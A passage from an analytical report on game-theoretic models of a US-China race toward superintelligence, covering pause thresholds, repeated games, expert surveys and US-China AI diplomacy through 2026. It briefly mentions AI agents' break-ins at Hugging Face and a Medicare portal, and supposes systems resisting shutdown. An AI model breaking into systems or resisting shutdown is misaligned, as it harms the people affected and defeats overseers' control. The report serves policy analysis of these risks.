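| W | The winner's advantage, from 0 if the loser does equally well to 1 if the loser gets nothing | 1 |
| C | The cost of a catastrophe, when a safe win is worth 1 | To be found |
| σ | Technological uncertainty, which makes a lead count for less | 0.1 |
| s | The chance that the winner avoids a catastrophe | 1 after pausing, 0.85 after racing |

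W now measures how much of the value of winning the loser misses, whereas in the LessWrong post it stood for that value itself.

If two equally advanced rivals both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of a safe win. Counting a safe win as 1 and a loss as 0, the pause is worth 0.5 to each. A state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning to 82 percent, but a win by racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If C is the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale, racing alone is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C) on average, which falls to 0.5 when C is about 1.6. Above that level, a state whose rival has paused should pause too.

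The general formulas use two more quantities. The first is P, the leader's chance of winning if both sides make the same choice, which equals 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). The second is b, the speed gained by racing, which equals (1 − s)/σ.

- The leader should answer a pause with a pause if C is at least (1 − P) × W(1 − e^(−b))/(1 − s) − 1.
- The leader should answer a race with a pause if C is at least (1 − P) × sW(e^b − 1)/(1 − s) − 1.

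The laggard's thresholds are the same, with P in place of 1 − P. For equal rivals, P is one half, and the second formula gives about 8.9. If a catastrophe is worse than that, each state should pause regardless of what the other does.

This could never happen in the LessWrong model unless building made catastrophe certain. It can happen here because the risk depends on how careful the winner was. A state that pauses while an equal rival races still has an 18 percent chance of winning, and if it wins, everyone is safe. When the catastrophe is bad enough, that chance of a safe win is worth more to the state than the higher chance of winning it would get by racing.

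The two models also differ on how bad a catastrophe must be for restraint to be the better choice, mostly because they measure gains and losses from different starting points. At a 15 percent risk, the loss from a catastrophe must be 5.7 times the value of winning in the LessWrong formula, but only 1.6 times in Roussel and colleagues' model. Roussel and colleagues measure from the position of a loser who gets nothing, while the LessWrong post measures from a joint pause. Their 1.6 becomes 4.2 when measured from a joint pause. The remaining difference arises because a lone racer in their model sometimes loses.

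Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four "worlds". In Preemption, the only stable outcome is a race. In Trust, a race and a joint pause are both stable, as in a stag hunt. In Safe Harmony, only the joint pause is stable. In Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard races. Equal rivals are in Preemption when C is below 1.6, in Trust when it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony when it is above 8.9.

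### Why the laggard is harder to persuade

The thresholds move apart as soon as one state is ahead. These are the lowest values of C at which each side should pause, with the other variables as before:

| Capability gap (Δ) | Leader, if the laggard pauses | Laggard, if the leader pauses | Leader, if the laggard races | Laggard, if the leader races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
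| 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | Always pauses | 3.6 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

With a gap of 0.1, the leader has a 73 percent chance of winning if both pause, so it gives up little by being careful. The laggard has only a 27 percent chance, and cutting corners is its best hope of catching up. At a gap of 0.2, Subversion becomes possible. If C is 2, for instance, the leader should pause even if the laggard races, and the laggard should race to take advantage of the leader's pause.

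If the United States is ahead, the model implies that China would join a pause only if it feared a catastrophe far more than the United States does. The model also formalizes the suspicion that a freeze would lock in the American lead, since the leader remains the likely winner after a joint pause. But nobody knows where a lead of several months falls on the model's scale, so it's unclear which of its four worlds describes the two countries.

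A leader could make a pause more attractive by promising to share the benefits. If the loser kept 30 percent of the prize, W would fall from 1 to 0.7, and the laggard's threshold at a gap of 0.1 would drop from 2.8 to about 1.65. But the laggard would have to believe the promise, and it would have little power to enforce it against a rival that owned a superintelligence.

Roussel and colleagues write that a race is most likely when rivals are neck and neck, but their formulas don't support this for small gaps. A race is the only stable outcome up to a C of 1.6 when rivals are equal, and up to 2.8 when the gap is 0.1. This range shrinks again only when the gap is large enough for the leader to pause regardless. A modest lead may therefore be the worst situation for an agreement.

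The results are also sensitive to σ, which measures how far luck can overcome a lead or a head start. Doubling it to 0.2 cuts the thresholds for equal rivals from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and conclude that such uncertainty favours restraint. But in the formulas someone always builds superintelligence, so the model is of little use for analysing a race towards something that might not exist.

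In the model, a higher risk of catastrophe from racing makes a joint pause easier to sustain but a lone pause harder to justify. If the assumed risk is 30 percent instead of 15 percent, the first threshold for equal rivals falls from 1.6 to 0.6, but the second rises from 8.9 to about 21. The second threshold rises because safety slows development in the model, so a state that takes more risk also moves faster. At the higher risk, a state that paused alone would have almost no chance of winning the race.

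Roussel and colleagues chose the 15 percent figure by judgement after looking at surveys, including one in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of disasters on this scale. They also argue that C, as governments perceive it, is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the founding of government safety institutes. These are signs of growing concern, but they don't measure what a government would sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

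### Choosing more than once

Governments can revise their choice between racing and pausing as they set budgets each year and watch what their rivals do. The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues begins with a single choice and then lets states choose repeatedly, so it is a good test of whether repetition helps.

In the single-choice version, two countries decide whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. One of them always succeeds, and the first to do so gets A while the second gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger. When only one accelerates, the other has a chance x of finishing first, where x is less than half. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is greater than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham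 and colleagues call a coordination game.

Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. A country that accelerates alone then gains 0.3 × 80 = 24. If its rival held back, the country would still accelerate if the harm from the danger, c, were 10, but not if c were 30. If it expected its rival to accelerate, it would always accelerate too, because it would suffer c either way. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this could change if two reckless countries were more dangerous than one.

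In the repeated version, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and until it does, both countries benefit from ordinary AI. They could agree to develop at the normal pace, with both accelerating for good if either one does. Suppose that, in the prisoner's dilemma where the danger does 10 units of harm, a round without AGI gives each country 3 if both keep to the normal pace and 2 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone gets 5. Keeping the agreement is then better if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round (87, against about 73 for breaking it), but breaking it is better if the chance is 50 percent (65.5, against 63 for keeping it).

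The stakes are identical in both cases, but the agreement survives only when AGI seems far off. As AGI gets closer, states have fewer future rounds in which to punish a cheater, and a lucky cheater may win before the punishment begins. An early agreement would be easier to keep but harder to motivate, because governments may not take the danger seriously until AGI is close.

Repetition helps sustain restraint only under certain conditions. Each country has to notice when the other accelerates. When AGI is distant, joint restraint also has to leave both countries better off in the meantime than joint acceleration would, which is far from obvious if faster development brings in revenue sooner. And if everyone knew which round would be the last, cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma would break down. Nobody would hold back in the final round, so nobody would have a reason to hold back in the one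 before it, and so on back to the first.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also from RAND, Root (2026) started with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Repeated play, "wonder weapons" and the option of striking first all intensified the competition. Conditions for cooperation appeared only when Root added existential and systemic risks that build up over time.

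### What each verdict assumes

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make the most confident case that states face a stag hunt. They accept two claims made by people who want the United States to race: superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care above all about survival. They argue that these claims count against racing, because the more decisive the advantage, the greater the dangers of preventive war, loss of control and dictatorship at home.

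Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would rather hold back if the other did. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table matches their text only if the second player's payoff is listed first.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. If both holding back were worth 3 to each state instead of 10, that chance would have to be more than one in two. Their claim that verification could be "far from perfect" therefore depends on how much better than racing they assume joint restraint to be.

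The result depends mostly on the second assumption. A state that cares only about survival values victory only as protection from its rival, and once the rival has stopped, it needs no protection. In the LessWrong formula, W and the crossover are then both zero, so any risk of catastrophe is enough to make a joint pause stable. If the state also wants wealth, prestige or the power to remake the world, W is greater than zero, and the prisoner's dilemma returns when the risk is small enough.

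States that prioritize survival can still end up racing. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as disastrous as losing control, so it builds. Inspections that lowered the chance of China doing so to below 10 percent would reverse the decision without changing either country's values.

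Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the view of people who favour racing and revise it in three steps.

| View of the race | Neither races | Racing alone | Both race | Holding back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates of racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning is also worth less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation also brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

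The first revision makes a joint race worse but leaves the prisoner's dilemma intact, because racing alone still beats joint restraint. The second makes those two outcomes equally good. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, but a state still can't do worse by racing, and it does better if its rival races. Only the third revision creates a stag hunt. They devote much of their argument to how bad a joint race would be, but restraint becomes the better choice only if a state prefers joint restraint to racing alone.

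They may have been too cautious in the first revision, since a state that races alone could also lose control, and lowering its payoff from 4 to below 3 would already create a stag hunt. They also note that extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival, which their numbers don't reflect. They ask readers to take only the order of the numbers seriously, so the numbers shouldn't be used to calculate how much confidence a state needs. They don't decide what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They answer that no rival is certain to race, and that a state's own restraint makes its rival less likely to do so.

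Restraint also differs between the models. In the LessWrong post and *The Manhattan Trap*, it means that nobody builds superintelligence. For Abraham and colleagues, it means development at a normal pace, and AGI still arrives, so their results support agreements not to cut corners more directly than they support a moratorium. Roussel and colleagues model something in between, a temporary pause that ends with a safe winner. A government might accept one of these kinds of restraint and refuse another.

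A joint race is stable in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, so observers can't tell which game two governments are playing just because they are racing. Each may want to exploit the other's restraint, or each may be waiting for the other to stop. Observers could distinguish the two cases by how one government behaved once it had good reason to believe its rival had paused, but neither has yet faced that choice over frontier AI.

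### More players, and players within players

Nearly all of this analysis assumes two players. Roussel and colleagues defend the simplification by arguing that few countries have the computers and experts to compete, but they expect that more players would make a pause harder. A stag hunt illustrates why. Suppose that a state will pause only if it is at least 44 percent sure that everyone else will, and that each rival has an independent 90 percent chance of pausing. With one rival, the odds are well above that threshold, but with ten, the chance that all of them pause is only 35 percent, so the state won't pause.

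The models also treat each country as a single decision-maker. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments steer their companies, and that both governments see the same dangers and rewards. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a governing party has interests of its own. An American president who expects an election within four years may value a boom before the vote more than a smaller risk of disaster after it. The choice then depends on the leader's payoffs, which may differ from the country's.

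A government that would gladly pause AI development may preside over companies that are racing one another. This race is easier to stop than one between states, because a government can pass a law that stops all its companies at once, so none of them has to trust the others. No authority can do the same for the United States and China, so each would have to judge for itself whether the other feared a catastrophe enough to stop.

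## What happens if states are unsure how great the danger is, or disagree about it?

A government's beliefs about frontier AI, the subject of the third premise, also affect which game it is playing. Roussel and colleagues assume that both states make the same estimate of how bad a catastrophe would be, and leave differing beliefs to later work. In practice, two governments could look at the same AI systems and reach opposite conclusions about whether to hold back.

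### A believer and a sceptic

Suppose that winning the race is worth 10, losing it −10 and a catastrophe −90, as in the earlier example based on the LessWrong post. One government puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent and the other at 5 percent. The table shows the value each government expects from every outcome, listing the more worried government's figure first.

| | Sceptic pauses | Sceptic builds |
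|---|---|---|
| Believer pauses | 0 and 0 | −26 and 5 |
| Believer builds | −10 and −14 | −18 and −4.5 |

The sceptic does better by building, whatever the believer does. The believer would rather pause if the sceptic did, but it expects the sceptic to build, so it builds too. Inspections wouldn't help, because they would only confirm that the sceptic was building.

The sceptic might still accept a deal. Even at a 5 percent risk, it prefers a joint pause, worth 0, to a joint race, worth −4.5. But it could get 5 by building while the believer paused. A reward for pausing or a penalty for building, worth slightly more than 5, would remove that incentive. The believer would be better off providing the reward than racing, since it expects to lose 18 in a race.

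Two states that both believe the danger is serious can also end up racing if each thinks the other doubts it. With these payoffs, a state that puts the risk at 20 percent will pause only if it is at least 44 percent sure that its rival will pause too, so it must be at least that sure that its rival is also worried. That worry is hard to prove. A state that is behind has a reason to exaggerate the danger to slow the leader down, so the leader may dismiss its warnings even when they are sincere.

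### Not knowing where the danger begins

Governments could agree that AI might be catastrophic without knowing how capable a system must be before people lose control of it. Experiments on climate negotiations suggest that uncertainty about such a threshold can ruin cooperation even when everyone fears the same loss.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, everyone lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding. Where the required number of chips or the size of the loss was uncertain,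 a computerised spinning wheel determined it after the students had bought their chips.

| Chips the group needed | Loss if it fell short | Groups that avoided the loss | Average number of chips bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| 150 | Between €10 and €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| Between 100 and 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Between 100 and 200 | Between €10 and €20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

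Talking helped only when the students knew how many chips they needed. In that case, 98 percent bought at least as many as they had pledged. When the number was uncertain but the loss was fixed, they proposed higher targets, but 82 percent bought fewer chips than they had pledged.

Some arithmetic explains the difference. Suppose a group needs exactly 150 chips and nine students have bought 15 each. The tenth can buy the last 15 for €6. Buying none would save that €6 but cost the student €15.75, because the student would lose €15 when the group missed its target and forgo €0.75 in payments from the missing chips. Buying them would still make sense if the loss were only €10, which is why uncertainty about its size did no harm. Barrett, who worked out the theory in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013), writes that in such cases "nature herself enforces" the agreement.

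When the group might need anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, each extra chip in that range makes the group only one percentage point safer. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the usual €0.05, but the chip costs €1. The chip is worth €2 to all ten students together, so the group should buy all 200. The students are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, although the loss they fear hasn't changed.

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) compared five ranges of uncertainty in a similar experiment with 500 students. When the group needed between 145 and 155 chips, four groups out of ten bought enough to be certain of safety, and the other six bought enough for at least a 30 percent chance of safety. When the range was 140 to 160, every group failed. The paper's theory predicts that cooperation can last if the range is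 no wider than X/(c − b), where X is the loss, c is the price of an expensive chip and b is what a chip pays its buyer. Here the limit is 15/(1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips, which is more than the first range of 10 but less than the second range of 20.

Uncertainty about where the danger begins makes restraint on AI harder to achieve. If everyone knew that systems above a certain level of capability escaped control, no government would have a reason to build one. Since nobody knows the level, each government can tell itself that a system slightly more capable than the last will probably be safe. A treaty could set a definite ceiling on training, but crossing it would not automatically cause a disaster, so the parties would have to punish violations themselves. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend that approach for the climate, citing the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty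 that protects the ozone layer.

Under the formula, cooperation can survive more uncertainty when the potential loss is very large. If the students had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, cooperation could in theory have survived a range of 158 chips, more than enough for the case where they needed between 100 and 200. Extinction would be a far greater loss, relative to what a government would give up by holding back, than any a student could face in a laboratory. A government that believed extinction was possible might therefore hold back even if it had little idea where the danger began, though one that expected only an expensive accident probably wouldn't.

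The comparison with AI is loose in other ways. Safety in the experiment depended on the group's total, so generous students could make up for a mean one. The AI problem is harder because a single reckless developer could cause a disaster however careful the others were. But governments can watch and reward each other for years, whereas the students bought their chips anonymously and only once.

### A race between strangers

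None of the students could win anything by beating the others. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied people who could win a prize by beating a rival. They recruited participants online, 340 of whom finished, and paired them as competing companies developing a technology. In each round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units of the experiment's currency, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned a small amount each round.

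| A player's choice | Payment if the rival chose Safe | Payment if the rival chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the pair. When the maximum was 90 percent, two players who always chose Unsafe over nine rounds could expect about 7 units each, compared with 59 if both always chose Safe.

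Players often chose Unsafe anyway. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that a person's general willingness to gamble would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players did choose Unsafe less often at 60 or 90 percent than at 10 percent. (One caption in the paper states the opposite, but the test statistics and the discussion point this way.)

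The rival's last move predicted people's choices better. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Falling behind had a less certain effect. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' opening moves (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction, with more risk-taking by those who were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns in exploratory analyses after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would have to confirm them.

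The players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment did not model a shared catastrophe. A careful player was completely safe from the rival's mistakes, but even a careful state could be harmed by a rival's mistakes with superintelligence. Caution therefore protected the players more than it would protect states in a real AI race, and many players still weren't cautious. If governments behave similarly, convincing them of the danger won't be enough to make them cautious while they can see a rival taking risks.

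### Knowing how far the rival has got

The players could see each other's progress after every round. Governments know less about their rivals' progress, and knowing more might not make them safer. Roussel and colleagues summarise *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), an early model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, as showing that knowing too much about a rival's progress makes a disaster more likely because it encourages developers to skimp on safety. Roussel and colleagues suspect that uncertainty about who is ahead would also make a pause easier to sustain. They did not test this, but their formulas can be adapted to do so.

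In the paper's winner-takes-all example, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a laggard that knows it is behind by 0.1 will join a pause only if a catastrophe is at least 2.8 times as bad as a safe win is good. If each state thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind, both will accept a pause once a catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad, because a laggard that doesn't know it is losing has less reason to gamble.

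Information can also lower the risk. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) examines this problem for states, and Roussel and colleagues' model illustrates how a leader could benefit from learning that it is still ahead. In that model, if a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, a leader ahead by 0.2 should pause even if the laggard races. The leader would then win 62 percent of the time, and the chance of a catastrophe would be about 6 percent. If the leader wrongly thought that the laggard had drawn level and would race, it would race too, and the chance of a catastrophe would be 15 percent.

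Learning how good a rival's systems are therefore tends to be dangerous when a state finds that it is slightly behind, and helpful when a state that is ahead but nervous finds that it has time to spare. Inspectors can't know in advance which they will find, so an agreement might do better to let them confirm that a rival has stopped but not measure how good its systems are.

### What researchers and the public think

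AI researchers disagree widely about the danger. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest survey by AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. The group collected the answers in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. It emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

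The survey's respondents estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers who answered the same question in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The doubling of the median probably exaggerates the change. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next.

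The spread of answers matters more for governments than the median. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the lowest quarter of answers were at or below 1 percent and the highest quarter at or above 25 percent. With the payoffs used above, a state that believed the danger was 1 percent would be in a prisoner's dilemma. A state that believed it was 25 percent would be in a stag hunt, and would pause if it saw at least a one-third chance that its rival would too. The median answer, 10 percent, is exactly the threshold between the two games.

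Portfolio notes that the sample probably contains too few people from frontier AI companies, which now publish less at the venues that AI Impacts used. The answers also predate the AI agents' break-ins of 2026. The wording is another problem, because a leader might rank extinction and disempowerment differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert answers can depend heavily on how a question is put. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they put the date at 2098.

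*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

Many Americans appear gloomier than the typical researcher. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a Yahoo News and YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults from October 2025. In that poll, 53 percent said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63 percent said the same about AI becoming too advanced for humans to control. In a 2023 YouGov poll, which Roussel and colleagues mention, 43 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. The first poll asked about likelihood and the second about concern, so comparing them can't show whether fear has grown. Polls of Americans also can't show what people in China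 believe, and an agreement would need both governments to be worried.

### Why alarm need not change policy

Because experts are so divided, a government can find respectable ones to support whatever it already wants to do. Low estimates of the danger may also mislead a government that relies on them. A commenter on Hanania's article suggested that some optimistic forecasters expect governments to restrict AI before it becomes dangerous. If a government decided not to restrict AI because of those forecasts, it would make them wrong.

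Voters' fears don't necessarily create pressure for a treaty either. In the Yahoo News poll, 85 percent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Telling a pollster that AI may destroy humanity requires no sacrifice, whereas a moratorium could mean giving up better medicines, higher wages or a lead over China. Pollsters rarely ask people how much of that they would give up. China's leaders don't face competitive elections, though they may still care about public unrest.

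Roussel and colleagues accept that public concern does not always change policy, but they think expert warnings about AI did change it. One of their examples is President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to share safety test results with the government. Such measures are much less burdensome than a pause would be, and they may not last. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

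### What could bring beliefs together

Incidents can change opinion faster than surveys or forecasts do. A Bloomberg article that Insider.gr published in Greek in September 2026 says people who predicted an AI catastrophe had been losing the argument for most of the previous two years. It suggests that the break-in at Hugging Face that July and the disclosures that followed spread their fears to the public.

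A frightening incident could persuade a sceptical government to support a joint pause, even if it still thinks the risk is lower than its rival does. Suppose that one government puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent and the other at 5 percent, and both think an incident was three times as likely to happen if AI is that dangerous as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, a formula for updating beliefs, the first government should now put the risk at 43 percent and the sceptic at 14 percent. Their estimates are further apart, but both are now above the 10 percent level at which a joint pause becomes stable. The sceptic would still need to be about 70 percent sure that its rival would pause.

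That works only if both governments draw the same lesson. A sceptic might blame the Hugging Face break-in on one company's careless testing and learn nothing from it about AI in general. A Chinese official might conclude that Americans can't be trusted with powerful AI but that Chinese developers can. That official would have a stronger reason to want the United States to stop, but no new reason to stop China's own programme. An accident in a country's own best laboratory would be harder to explain away, as would a result that both countries could reproduce on their own systems, particularly if they had agreed beforehand what it would mean.

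Evidence may also have to be quite precise. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested whether a warning could help groups that did not know at the start how much money they needed to contribute. Each group had six players, who began with $40 each and played ten rounds. If the group had not paid enough into a common account by the end, the players lost 90 percent of their remaining money. Some groups knew that they needed $120. Others knew only that the amount was between $0 and $240, and some of these received a warning halfway through that narrowed the range.

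| What the group knew by the end | Groups that paid at least $120 |
|---|---|
| It needed $120 | 9 of 10 |
| It needed between $0 and $240 | 3 of 10 |
| After a vague warning, between $84 and $156 | 4 of 10 |
| After a precise warning, between $108 and $132 | 7 of 10 |

The precise warning clearly raised payments in the second half of the game. Successes also rose from three to seven, but with so few groups, that could be due to chance. Only two of the groups given the precise warning paid the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety, although this was just $22 per player.

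A break-in by an AI agent resembles the vague warning, because it shows that systems can misbehave but not how close they are to escaping control. Repeated tests in which systems above a certain level of ability resisted shutdown would be more like the precise one. But such evidence could arrive late. Barrett and Dannenberg caution that early signs of a climate tipping point may leave little time to act. Similarly, by the time an AI system convinces the last sceptics, it might already be too capable to stop.

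## What have the American and Chinese governments said and agreed?

The argument's third premise is that governments believe unrestrained frontier AI threatens their survival. Outsiders can't see what officials in Washington and Beijing privately believe, so they have to judge by what the two governments have promised since 2023, what they have refused to do, and what either has given up. The promises alone prove little, because a government that thought the danger imaginary might still sign a warning about it to look responsible or to keep a rival talking.

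### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

In November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They warned that the most capable AI models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through misuse or because people failed to control them. Both governments have therefore endorsed something close to the second premise. But the signatories didn't claim that any state's survival was at risk or promise to limit AI development.

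American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first formal talks on AI. The Chinese government reported that they had discussed AI's risks, its governance and its use in economic development, and that China wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for global rules. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks largely as a way to steady its relationship with the United States, as it had treated climate talks. The American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, treated them as a way to manage a security risk. The talks produced no joint statement and stalled after one meeting. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) conclude from this, in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, that each delegation needs both senior officials and technical experts.

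President Biden and President Xi Jinping made a more specific promise when they met in Lima in November 2024. The White House announced that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and an official Chinese summary included the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Neither side offered the other a way to verify the promise. The United States gave up nothing by agreeing, because it had already made this promise on its own in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. For China, which had long resisted talks about nuclear arms, the statement was a small concession.

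### A dialogue with two names

President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers Boeing aircraft, beef, rare earths, Iran and North Korea, but not AI. China's Foreign Ministry announced on 19 May that the two presidents had agreed to start a dialogue between their governments on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. Two days later Trump confirmed that he had discussed AI safeguards with Xi, though most of what he recalled was about the AI race. He told reporters that Xi "acknowledges how well we're doing" (Guldogan, *Trump says he discussed AI safeguards with China's Xi*, 2026).

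The dialogue took shape in September, when Xi came to Washington. In the days before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent negotiated with the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Trump then lowered expectations by writing on social media that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same. At the White House, Xi said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Xi's words don't contradict Trump's, although Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026) presents them as a contrast. A government can want people to stay in control of AI without accepting any limit on how fast it develops.

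The two governments published separate accounts of what they had agreed, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
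| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Emergencies | A communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |

Apart from the names, the accounts match almost word for word, which suggests that officials settled the wording together. The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, including chatbots, so the American name for the dialogue doesn't mean that the two sides agreed to discuss machines far more capable than people. Bessent had called it the "U.S.-China AI Dialogue" earlier that week. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House claimed both sides had agreed to use the new term. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The disagreement is mostly harmless,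 but it could cause confusion if officials later want to single out superintelligence in the usual sense.

The choice of negotiators may matter more than the dialogue's name. China's Commerce Ministry said that He and Bessent would lead the dialogue as part of their existing trade talks, and that they had already held the first session in September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Both men have the authority to strike deals, but neither runs an organisation that tests AI models. Because the dialogue is part of the trade talks, a dispute over tariffs could now interrupt it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither government yet has an institution that combines technical testing with authority over national security, so even willing officials would struggle to run such a dialogue well.

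### Is anyone on the line?

Bessent suggested that the two governments could agree on how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control, or to the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. On 10 November he said he also expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

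The governments had promised to hold another session of the dialogue by the end of November, but it is unclear whether they did. Reports from the presidents' next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, describe a conversation between the leaders, not a working session.

The incident channel doesn't appear to be working yet either. In September, nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the channel's scope and operation were still unclear by the Shenzhen summit. It says the two sides had agreed in principle "to explore" the arrangement, a weaker commitment than the promise to establish a channel that both governments published in September.

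Even with a working channel, each government could share only what it knew. If an American company were as slow to report a break-in at a Chinese ministry as OpenAI was with the Medicare portal, Washington might not find out in time to warn anyone. Washington might also hesitate to admit the intrusion, because Beijing could treat the message as a confession of espionage.

Beijing could be equally reluctant to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Aalok Mehta, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times before the September summit that a hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much each government prioritized it.

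### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

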